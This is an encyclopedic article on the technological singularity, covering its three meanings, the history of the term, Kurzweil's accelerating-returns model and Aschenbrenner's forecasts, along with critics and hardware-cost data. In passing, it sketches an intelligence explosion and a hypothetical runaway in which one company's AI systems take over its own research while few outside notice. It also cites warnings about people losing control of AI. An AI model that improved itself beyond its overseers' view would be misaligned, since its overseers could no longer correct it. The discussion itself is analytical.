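# The technological singularity since the 2010s: its revival with generative AI, the arguments, and the forecasting record

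## Three meanings of the word singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history, caused by accelerating progress in machine intelligence. Its proponents expect that technology will then change too quickly for people to follow or control. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century and spread through science fiction, popular science and research on artificial intelligence (AI). It returned to public debate with the generative AI of the 2020s, and by 2026 the heads of several AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

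People use the word "singularity" for quite different predictions, so whether they are right depends a good deal on which one they mean. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the predictions into three schools. The first holds that technological change accelerates along curves regular enough to forecast. The second holds that nobody can forecast what happens once smarter-than-human minds exist. The third expects an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines set off a runaway cycle of improvement. Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim, and he complained about writers who blend the schools into "Singularity paste".

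Yudkowsky also asked that any meaning of the word come with an argument. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops at its fastest, just before it slows down. He rejected this as a bare definition because nothing in particular follows from it.

### Where the word came from

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, and astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) was the first person known to apply it to history, in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article on his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history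 of the race". Later writers often attribute the wording to von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word in a 1983 magazine article, a 1986 novel and then *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it, Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, which is fair only for the modern sense, because Ulam's article appeared 25 years before Vinge's first.

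### Accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularise the idea that technological acceleration can be forecast. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The definition rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He argued that most people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they expect the next fifty years to bring roughly as much change as the last fifty.

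For the core claim to be true, the time between comparable advances would have to keep getting shorter, over a long period and in many technologies. Someone has to decide which advances count as comparable. The strong claim also requires that forecasters read dates off the curves in advance and that the inventions arrive on those dates. If doubling times lengthened in all these technologies and no new technology took over from the old ones, that would be evidence against both claims.

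### Exponential growth and faster kinds

Kurzweil explains exponential growth with a parable about a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. When they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, the owner decides that he can safely go on holiday. He comes back a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings were enough to cover the lake, because they multiply the pads 128-fold. If the pads double every three days, this takes 21 days. Their growth is exponential because the doubling time stays constant.

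Super-exponential growth eventually outpaces every exponential, typically because the doubling time shrinks. Suppose that the pads take three days to double the first time, one-half of three days the second time, one-third of three days the third time, and so on. Their number eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it is still finite on every future date. Kurzweil claims something close to this for computing, which he calls "double" exponential growth because the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially.

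A finite-time singularity is more extreme. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: three days, then one and a half, then three quarters of a day. The total time stays under six days no matter how many doublings occur, so the number of pads passes every finite level before the sixth day ends.

| Time that each doubling takes | First 7 doublings | First 100 doublings | Date before which growth passes every finite level |
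|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 days | 21 days | 300 days | None |
| 3 days divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | 7.8 days | 15.6 days | None |
| 3 days, then half the previous time | Just under 6 days | Just under 6 days | Day 6 |

No real lake has room for this. A finite-time singularity in a model of the real world is best read as a sign that something outside the model, such as space, energy or money, will run short before the predicted date. The changes before then may still be dramatic.

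Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite and continuous, but to become so high that people without technological enhancement will experience the change as a rupture. He acknowledges that this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

### The horizon

Vinge argued that technology would soon produce intelligence greater than human, and he listed several routes: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. He compared the resulting change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that outdid people by a similar margin would bring an equally large change. He called this a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers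 had encountered it first, because even their most careful extrapolations now reached a point beyond which they could not foresee the future.

Yudkowsky's strong version of the claim is based on an analogy with chess. To predict the moves of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

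The defensible claim is that forecasts would become far worse than usual rather than impossible. A player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat him, and some broad features of a world with superhuman minds may be predictable in the same way. Kurzweil wrote that he found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look past the horizon. Vinge also speculated about what lay beyond it. In the same paper, he discussed whether the human race would die out and guessed that machines of roughly human ability would survive as components of larger minds.

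Confirming even this would first require a mind above the human level. After it arrived, forecasters with a good record would have to start failing on the kinds of questions they used to get right. Without such a mind, a run of bad forecasts would prove little, since wars and pandemics also spoil forecasts.

Vinge also described what people would see if he were wrong. Hardware performance would level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. There would be very powerful machines, but none would "wake up", and there would be no intellectual runaway. He expected that people would regard this period as a golden age and that it would also be the end of progress.

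### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good had described the runaway decades earlier. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough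 to tell them how to keep it under control.

Yudkowsky compares the strong form of this claim to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in all, counting the first, and the process dies out. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

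Signs of an intelligence explosion would include AI systems designing AI and their successors doing it better. Both could happen without an explosion, so a stricter sign is needed, which is progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This can be called self-sustaining acceleration. It is hard to test for because AI companies have rarely held any of these inputs fixed. Faster progress in a year when they also doubled their staff and chips would be very weak evidence of it.

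### Levels, mechanism and process

Four terms come up constantly in this debate, and writers often use them interchangeably. Two of them, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, describe how capable a system is. An AGI matches people across most intellectual tasks, although definitions differ over which tasks and which people. *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers's reply to commentators on an earlier article, defines superintelligence as intelligence far above human levels.

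Neither definition specifies how to measure intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) adopted a measure that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2008. It divides a system's power to steer the world towards its goals by the resources it uses, so if two systems are equally powerful, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. Speed is another complication. Vinge called a humanlike mind that runs much faster "weak superhumanity", and thought that strong superhumanity would be profoundly different. He suggested that running a dog's mind for a thousand years might never produce one human insight.

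Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism that, in the broad sense, involves AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a narrower sense, in which a system improves its own capacity to improve. The paper follows the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in distinguishing "weak" from "strong" self-improvement. In the weak kind, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and the gains tail off. An example is Self-Refine, a technique in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and which stops helping after a few rounds. In the strong kind, the method of improvement itself improves. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this kind. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under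 way may therefore agree on the facts but define the term differently.

Finally, an intelligence explosion is the process of rapid escalation that recursive self-improvement might cause. Some authors reserve the term for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, but most use it for any very fast rise. Chalmers treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms, while Zhang and colleagues call the singularity the end state and the explosion the process that leads to it.

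AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement need not occur together. Engineers might build AGI and then make no further progress for decades. People might create a superintelligence that cannot improve its own design. Recursive self-improvement might continue for years with smaller gains each round.

### Two test cases

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did not keep the three claims apart. Good asked "who am I to guess" what principles later machines would devise, and he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted on organism.earth). Vinge wrote of an exponential runaway. Kurzweil's account includes machines that redesign themselves faster and faster.

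None of the core claims implies another. Technology could accelerate for centuries without producing a mind above the human level. Such a mind could appear, through a brain implant for instance, and make the future unpredictable without being able to build a mind better than itself. An intelligence explosion could follow a long period of slow, uneven progress, then stall early enough for people to foresee most of its consequences. The strong claims, however, tend to conflict. Yudkowsky points out that extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that the future becomes unpredictable, since the extension is a prediction. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, since progress should then run faster than the old trend.

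In one hypothetical case, an agreed measure of AI capability doubles every year for thirty years, driven throughout by human engineers with growing budgets. Starting at 1, it gains 1 unit in the first year and 512 in the tenth. Change accelerates in absolute terms and the curve is smooth enough to forecast, so the accelerating change school is right on both its core and its strong claim, though Kurzweil's further claim that the growth rate itself grows is false here. There is no intelligence explosion, because the thirtieth doubling takes as long as the first. Whether there is an event horizon depends on how high the curve goes. If it passes the human level in year twenty, forecasters might predict the next year's test scores precisely but still have no idea what the systems would do.

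A steady curve would not show whether people or AI systems were doing the research, however. AI systems might take over more and more of it while the remaining problems grew harder at the same pace, and the two effects could cancel. Constant doubling therefore rules out a runaway, but a feedback loop could still exist.

In a hypothetical runaway inside laboratories, one company's AI systems take over its AI research. Using the chips the company already has, they double algorithmic efficiency in six months, which halves the computing power needed for a given level of capability. The next doubling takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. Outside the laboratories, hospitals, building sites and courts carry on as before, and hardly anyone notices a difference for several years.

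*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, calls a runaway that improvements in software alone can drive a "software intelligence explosion". The other two types also need better chip technology, or both better chip technology and more chip production. Forethought thinks that AI will probably automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

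In this case Good's explosion has happened, and an engineer at the company could reasonably say that the singularity has begun. By Kurzweil's definition it has not, because human life has not been transformed. The horizon applies only to the laboratory's systems. Nobody can say what they will be able to do next quarter, while forecasts of harvests and house prices are about as good as ever. The delay would have surprised Vinge, who expected the post-human era to follow the runaway within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two.

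## Why interest returned with generative AI

Interest in the singularity has risen and fallen several times since Vinge's 1993 paper. In June 2023, the Axios article *The singularity is here, again* said the debate "comes in waves" and reported that Silicon Valley thinkers and entrepreneurs were obsessing about the subject again. Knowing how much attention the idea had before generative AI, and when that attention grew, helps identify the cause of this latest wave.

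### The idea in the 2010s

The idea already had a wide audience in the mid-2010s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) analysed how an intelligence explosion might unfold and why people would struggle to control the result. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a long post on the blog Wait But Why, presented the accelerating-change version. Urban imagined bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone else that much, the man would have to fetch a visitor from about 12,000 BC, and that visitor would have to go back more than 100,000 years to do the same. Urban used these shrinking gaps to explain Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. They make the idea vivid, but forecasters could not use them in calculations because nobody can measure how much progress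 would cause a fatal shock.

Sceptics had reasons too. According to Axios, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set out his doubts in 2011, and a group of researchers said in 2018 that they were halting work on human-like machines for lack of progress. The language models of the time, which are programs trained to predict text, did little to ease these doubts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), that OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could barely count to five. When someone asked for its ten favourite animals, its list included "Zebra and many other pea bugs".

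### Signs of a revival

The best figures on renewed interest are rough membership counts from online forums. The main Reddit forum about the singularity has about 4.0 million members, according to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a profile in a directory of online communities. Figures for a general AI forum better show when interest grew. The Hive Index's *About r/ArtificialInteligence* (the forum's name is misspelt) lists 24,000 members in 2021, 289,000 in 2023 and 757,000 in 2024, which suggests that interest in AI as a whole began to rise sharply at some point between 2021 and 2023.

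It is harder to show that interest in the singularity grew any faster than that. In the latest year covered by the two profiles, the singularity forum gained about 240,000 members, or 6 per cent, while the general forum gained 368,000, or more than 20 per cent. Exploding Topics' *Ai singularity*, a page from a company that tracks search trends, reports that searches for that phrase grew more than 99-fold. But it puts the current volume at only 9,900, which means the count started at about 100, where even a small increase in searches would produce a large multiple.

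The revival of interest in the singularity looks real, but it may only be part of a much larger boom in interest in AI. The share of AI news articles that are about the singularity would be a better test than the number of forum members, because people rarely leave forums.

The favoured meaning of "singularity" also seems to have changed. In 2015, Urban wrote about progress accelerating across all of history. In 2023, Axios described the singularity as the point when AI becomes self-improving and more powerful than humankind, which is much closer to Good's intelligence explosion.

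### A curve to extend

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published what became known as scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers increase its size, training data and computing power. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same percentage. OpenAI also released GPT-3 that year. Aschenbrenner regards it as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and by the estimates he uses, training it took about 75 times as much computation. GPT-3 could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy.

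This gave forecasters a measured relationship between progress and an input that companies could buy, which Urban's time travellers could not provide. The argument could now fit in a paragraph. In one summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it is roughly that AI's intelligence seems to be proportional to its "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), that effective compute is on track to grow another 1,000 to 10,000 times by the end of the decade, and that this growth would intuitively make AI smarter than people. The summary is followed by the question of whether this is "basically tracing a trendline".

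Scaling trendlines track a model's prediction error, which does not show when the model will acquire a particular skill. Forecasts of such skills could be far off, as they were for MATH, a set of difficult high-school competition problems. When its creators released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent of the problems. The creators warned that increasing budgets and model size would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning if existing trends continued. By the middle of 2022, the best score was 50 per cent, above the top of the range that professional forecasters had given the previous August. Google's Minerva reached that level partly by attempting each problem 64 times and choosing the most common answer, a method that has little to do with model size.

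Scaling laws probably helped revive interest among specialists, since those who argue that progress will be rapid cite them as their reason. They did not revive interest among the public. Membership of the general AI forum grew from 18,000 in 2020, the year of GPT-3, to only 24,000 in 2021.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a Reddit forum for its users opened the next day. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots have since gone from niche experiments to household names. News reports said ChatGPT reached a million users in its first week and 100 million within two months. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* concludes that this growth was unusually fast but probably not the record it was often said to be, since the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown faster.

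ChatGPT was new largely because ordinary people could use it. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Aschenbrenner cites an earlier OpenAI experiment in which raters liked a small model with this training about as much as a model more than 100 times larger without it. Members of the public who tried ChatGPT therefore saw several years of progress at once.

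In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. The model behind ChatGPT had gotten a D on his midterm exam, but two months after the bet, GPT-4 got an A.

The timing of the renewed interest fits ChatGPT's launch better than any other single cause. The general AI forum was twelve times as large in 2023 as in 2021, and about six months after the launch, Axios announced the singularity's "new moment", which it linked to recent advances in generative AI. GPT-4 came out so soon after ChatGPT that nobody can say how much of the renewed interest came from ChatGPT's ease of use and how much from the better model.

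Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, also began warning the public in the spring of 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and both men signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their warnings were about people losing control of powerful AI, which could happen without any of the three kinds of singularity. The warnings also came when the boom was well under way, and the Axios article mentions neither man.

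Warnings from Hinton and Bengio may have made the singularity a more respectable subject. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP, names the two as exceptions to general scepticism among academics. In it, Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, says that talk of superhuman AI provokes an "immune reaction" in politicians and the public because it sounds like science fiction. A warning from scientists of such standing plausibly weakens that reaction, but the evidence that it affected interest in the singularity is little more than a coincidence of dates.

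### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is the best-known attempt to predict an intelligence explosion from scaling trends. OpenAI had fired him that April, he says for seeking feedback on a safety document from outside experts. The New Atlantis reports that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. He defines AGI as a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

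He counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in effective compute. A threefold increase is about half an order of magnitude, and a 100,000-fold increase is five. He estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models has been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, mostly because companies have spent more on it. Algorithmic efficiency has been improving at about the same rate. The evidence for this is strongest in image recognition, where researchers published their methods for a decade. It is less certain for language models because the leading companies keep their recent methods secret.

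Together, the two trends add one order of magnitude a year, or nearly five between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027.

| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

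Aschenbrenner then adds gains that he does not convert into orders of magnitude. He calls them "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps from a model that already has the underlying ability, for example by letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it tools such as a web browser. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tools, supporting software and better training after the main run raised a single base model's success rate from 5 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. Aschenbrenner expected further gains of this kind to turn chatbots into something like remote workers by 2027. Such a worker would need to absorb the context of a job, operate a computer and think about a problem for the equivalent of months instead of minutes.

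He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. If about five orders of magnitude made that difference, he reasons, another five should take AI to the level of PhDs and the best experts in a field. He considers it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

In the second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes how AGI could lead to an intelligence explosion. He calculates that the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory. Even if this far larger workforce made algorithmic progress only ten times faster, a decade of improvements, worth about five orders of magnitude, would arrive within a year. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from the level of an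 expert.

#### The steps that critics reject

Few critics dispute that computing power has grown, but Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects to translating that growth into school ages. GPT-4 could outscore most high-school students in exams, but it failed at long multiplication and invented legal cases, which a student could be trusted not to do. If GPT-4 was not at the level of a high-school student, there is no reason to expect the next five orders of magnitude of growth to produce a model at the level of a researcher. Kannegieter also argued that language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems, that good training data might run out, and that nobody had a solution for models making things up. An automated researcher that fabricated even a small share of its results would soon base new work on false findings.

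Aschenbrenner conceded some of this, calling comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and saying there was "a very real chance" that progress would stall for lack of data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and the largest public collection of web text contains only about 30 trillion after a simple clean-up. He expected companies to solve the problem because they had overcome earlier obstacles. That is a reason for optimism, but it does not show what the solution would be.

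Some of Kannegieter's evidence is now out of date. He pointed out that the best model scored 43 per cent on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, against an average of 84 per cent for people. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had verified scores of about 98 per cent on the original version of the test. This undermines his claim that such puzzles were beyond language models. It is weaker evidence against his view that scale alone would not be enough, because companies had by then also trained models to reason at length before answering. Aschenbrenner had included that kind of improvement in his forecast, in a category he called "unhobbling".

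Aschenbrenner says the most compelling objection he has heard to the idea that automated researchers would lead to superintelligence came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, but a much smaller group of people at AI companies produces most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because academics lack the computing power to test their ideas. If so, 100 million automated researchers sharing one company's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

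Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and do not know the companies' methods. He also argues that automated researchers would choose their experiments better and make fewer mistakes, so they could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. The tenfold speed-up depends heavily on that estimate, which he supports mainly with conversations and comparisons between good and average researchers.

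He also has to show that the process would not quickly run out of easy discoveries. He estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If algorithms that are 100 times more efficient let a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, that is more than enough to find the next hundredfold improvement. But this calculation attributes all the progress to people. On his own trend, the computing power used to train leading models also grew about a hundredfold over those four years, and this probably contributed to the progress.

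#### This decade or much later

Aschenbrenner's essay expects much slower growth in effective compute after the early 2030s, a forecast that received less attention than the essay's dates. He argues that the current pace depends on gains that companies can make only once. Spending on a single computing cluster can grow from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but another decade of such growth would use up too much of the economy. Specialising chips for AI is another one-time gain. He therefore thinks AGI "might be a long way out" if it does not arrive within five to ten years. Under the law of accelerating returns, by contrast, progress should keep getting faster.

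### Cooler spells and doubting researchers

Enthusiasm rose unevenly after ChatGPT. Sherwood News' *Subpar* reports that the ChatGPT forum lost momentum in 2023, when it had 2.8 million members. Daily comments had peaked at 5,800 in May, and new members were joining more slowly. Aschenbrenner wrote his essay during a lull, when no company had released a clear successor to GPT-4 for a year and some commentators were saying that deep learning had hit a wall. In his blog post *Situational Awareness*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found it hard to imagine anyone in the US national security establishment reading the essay calmly. According to Every's *The AGI in 2027 Thesis*, however, most investors and founders at the time dismissed the prospect of AGI out of hand, although some of the largest technology companies were acting as if it were real.

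Interest cooled again after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users were disappointed, partly by the chatbot's personality, which has no bearing on whether AI can improve AI. OpenAI quickly restored paying customers' access to an older model.

A survey published in March 2025 is better evidence of doubt. It accompanied AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 475 people answered it. According to van der Weij's summary, 76 per cent of them thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that the panel behind the study saw large gaps in long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for past events.

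The survey shows that, two years into the boom, the simplest version of the scaling argument had not persuaded the academic field. It does not show that three-quarters of researchers rejected the singularity, or even that they expected AGI to take a long time, because someone could believe that new methods would produce AGI by 2030 and still give the sceptical answer. Even Aschenbrenner might have hesitated over the question, because his forecast depends on new techniques as well as scale. The sample also leaned towards universities, where 67 per cent of the respondents worked, against 19 per cent in companies.

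### Money and self-improving AI

In Barfield, Kristian Kersting, a leading AI researcher in Germany, suggests a commercial reason why companies make bolder forecasts than universities. Businesses have made huge investments that "have to pay off", so their leaders have an incentive to promise a great deal. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests, more charitably, that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies developing them. Both explanations could be true.

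Incentives alone do not explain why the forecasts changed when they did. *The case for AGI by 2030*, an introduction to the debate, records how company leaders became more confident within a few months. In November 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the rate of progress continues", and by January he was confident that his company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to "probably three to five years away" by January. Both men had just as much to gain from bold forecasts in the autumn. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, and such models were improving quickly, so a change in what the two men were seeing is at least as plausible an explanation as a change in marketing.

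Investment also contributed more directly, because investors who expected training compute to keep growing helped fund that growth. Aschenbrenner says rising investment is the main reason training compute grew about five times faster than Moore's law, the historical trend in chip performance. Investment therefore probably kept the revival going, but it is unlikely to have started it, since the largest sums came after ChatGPT.

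Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, also arrived too late to have started the revival. An early one, Devin, appeared in 2024. By Aschenbrenner's figures, GPT-4 could solve about 2 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, and Devin's supporting software raised this to between 14 and 23 per cent. Agents became far more capable and widely used from 2025, and AI companies began reporting that AI wrote much of their own code, so the idea of AI helping to build AI was no longer hypothetical. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* returned to Good's intelligence explosion and said the missing piece was a system that can reliably redesign and upgrade itself.

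By August 2026, investors were funding companies that aimed to build self-improving AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for this purpose. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, planned to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first, with money and computing power from Google. Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. The timing suggests that coding agents helped persuade investors to fund this work, although cheap capital and competition between laboratories could have had the same effect. The funding does not show that recursive self-improvement works, because investors will back a small chance of success if the potential return is large enough.

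## The law of accelerating returns

Of the three meanings of "singularity", accelerating change has the longest run of data behind it, and Kurzweil made most of the case for it. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, describes him as treating the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. The argument has four premises:

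1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for over a century, through several kinds of hardware.
2. This happens because each generation of technology helps to build the next.
3. Other fields, such as medicine, turn into information technologies and then improve in the same way.
4. Enough computing power, with the right software, produces human-level intelligence and soon far more.

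Someone could accept the first of these and doubt all the others.

### Kurzweil's equation

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, presents a simple mathematical model of the feedback between generations of technology. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. The result is ordinary exponential growth.

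Kurzweil thought that computing power had grown faster than exponentially. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. He derived this extra acceleration in two ways. One assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending. The growth rate itself then grows exponentially. The extra acceleration in this version comes entirely from increased spending, since with constant spending the model gives ordinary exponential growth.

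The other derivation needs no extra money. It uses the equation

dW/dt = W + W ln W

where ln W is the natural logarithm of W. Kurzweil justifies the second term as a network effect. When the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but less than twice as valuable. He takes the value to each user to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users, which makes the whole network of n users worth n log n.

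The logarithm speeds up growth gradually, because it doubles only when W is squared. The table compares W log W with a slower and a faster alternative, leaving out the equation's smaller first term. Each column gives the percentage growth rate as a multiple of the rate at W = 10.

| Knowledge (W) | If dW/dt is proportional to W | If proportional to W log W | If proportional to W² |
|---|---|---|---|
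| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 8 | 10 million |
| Infinite by a fixed date? | No | No | Yes |

Kurzweil gives the solution as W = exp(eᵗ), a double exponential. This solves the equation without its first term, and the full solution is the same curve divided by a constant. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that knowledge grows faster and faster but stays finite on every date.

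Kurzweil knew that the model could easily have given a different result. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the networking technology Ethernet, had proposed that a network's value grows with the square of its size. Putting W² into the equation produces a finite-time singularity, in which knowledge becomes infinite within a finite time. Kurzweil considered Metcalfe's rule an overstatement, found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thought that the data fitted a double exponential. These are sensible reasons, but the choice between W log W and W² still rests on an analogy between knowledge and Internet users, and nobody had measured how strongly knowledge about computers helps to produce more of it.

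### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) restates the law for information technologies and illustrates it with a graph of the best inflation-adjusted computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023. In *AI escape velocity*, a Bessemer Venture Partners interview, he gives the endpoints as 0.000007 and 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is roughly a 19-quadrillion-fold increase, or 54 doublings in 84 years, about one every 19 months. The book also reports that computing power per dollar had grown about 11,200-fold since 2005, and puts the current doubling time at about 16 months.

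These gains are very large and support the first premise, but they fit the double exponential badly. In 2001, Kurzweil believed that the doubling time was already down to a year and would keep shrinking. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about 11 months by 2023. A doubling time of 16 months is a little shorter than the average since 1939, so growth may have sped up somewhat, but far less than he claimed. The 2024 book describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

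Kurzweil's 2005 appendix forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of one human brain. By his own later figures, $1,000 bought about 1.3 × 10¹⁴. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) also points out this gap of two orders of magnitude. If calculations per dollar doubled every 16 months, the gap would close in the early 2030s.

Independent estimates mostly show slower growth in computing performance per dollar than Kurzweil's. *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI developers adopted for training neural networks. It found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, or about every two years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, using data up to early 2017, found that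 a tenfold improvement took 10 to 16 years.

The most recent figures come from the research institute Epoch AI, which divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Nearly all the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

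| Source | What it measures | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Notable computers | Around 2001 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Best machine available | 2005 to 2023 | 16 months |
| Epoch AI | AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023 to 2025 | 20 months |
| *Trends in GPU price-performance* | 470 GPU models | 2006 to 2021 | 2.5 years |
| AI Impacts | Cost of computing | Up to early 2017 | 3 to 5 years |

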